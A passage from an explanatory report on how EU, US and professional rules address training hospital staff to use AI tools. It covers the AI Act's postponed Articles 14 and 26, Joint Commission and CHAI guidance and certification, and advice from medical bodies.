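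Article 26 comes closest to requiring readiness, because a hospital has to choose competent people, not just offer them a course. It also makes hospitals responsible for the quality of the input data they control, which is a reason to train the people who collect it. It does not define competence or prescribe a test. The European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* give the full texts.

Neither article applies yet. The July regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product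 law protects people well enough for some of the Act's requirements to be limited. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to choose competent people is more secure.

Under the binding US rules mentioned earlier, makers of AI eye tests must supply training, and software developers must meet a disclosure requirement that ends this month. The main guidance for hospitals is a document by the Joint Commission and CHAI, which CHAI (2025) announced on 17 September 2025. It is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The last of its seven elements is education and training, which *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in *JAMA*, summarises as role-specific training, with documentation and guidance on each tool. Digital Health Insights (2025) adds that the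 guidance calls for general AI literacy.

In 2026 the Joint Commission began to certify hospitals for responsible use of AI, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The scheme is voluntary, and Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Certification covers education and training, among other areas, but it assesses the organisation and does not validate individual tools, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. A nurse who moves to a certified hospital therefore still needs training on each AI tool the ward uses.

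Professional bodies also offer only advice. Health Education England, since merged into NHS England, published a list of requirements that sets out what users of a product should know but does not oblige hospitals to check that they know it. The paper by Dash and colleagues is an official document of the American College of Emergency Physicians, whose board endorsed it in 2025. It notes that no national standard guides education about AI in emergency medicine, and proposes adding skills such as appraising an algorithm to specialist training and to the continuing education that qualified doctors must complete. Emergency doctors would have to learn these skills only if the bodies that set the requirements for training and continuing education agreed.
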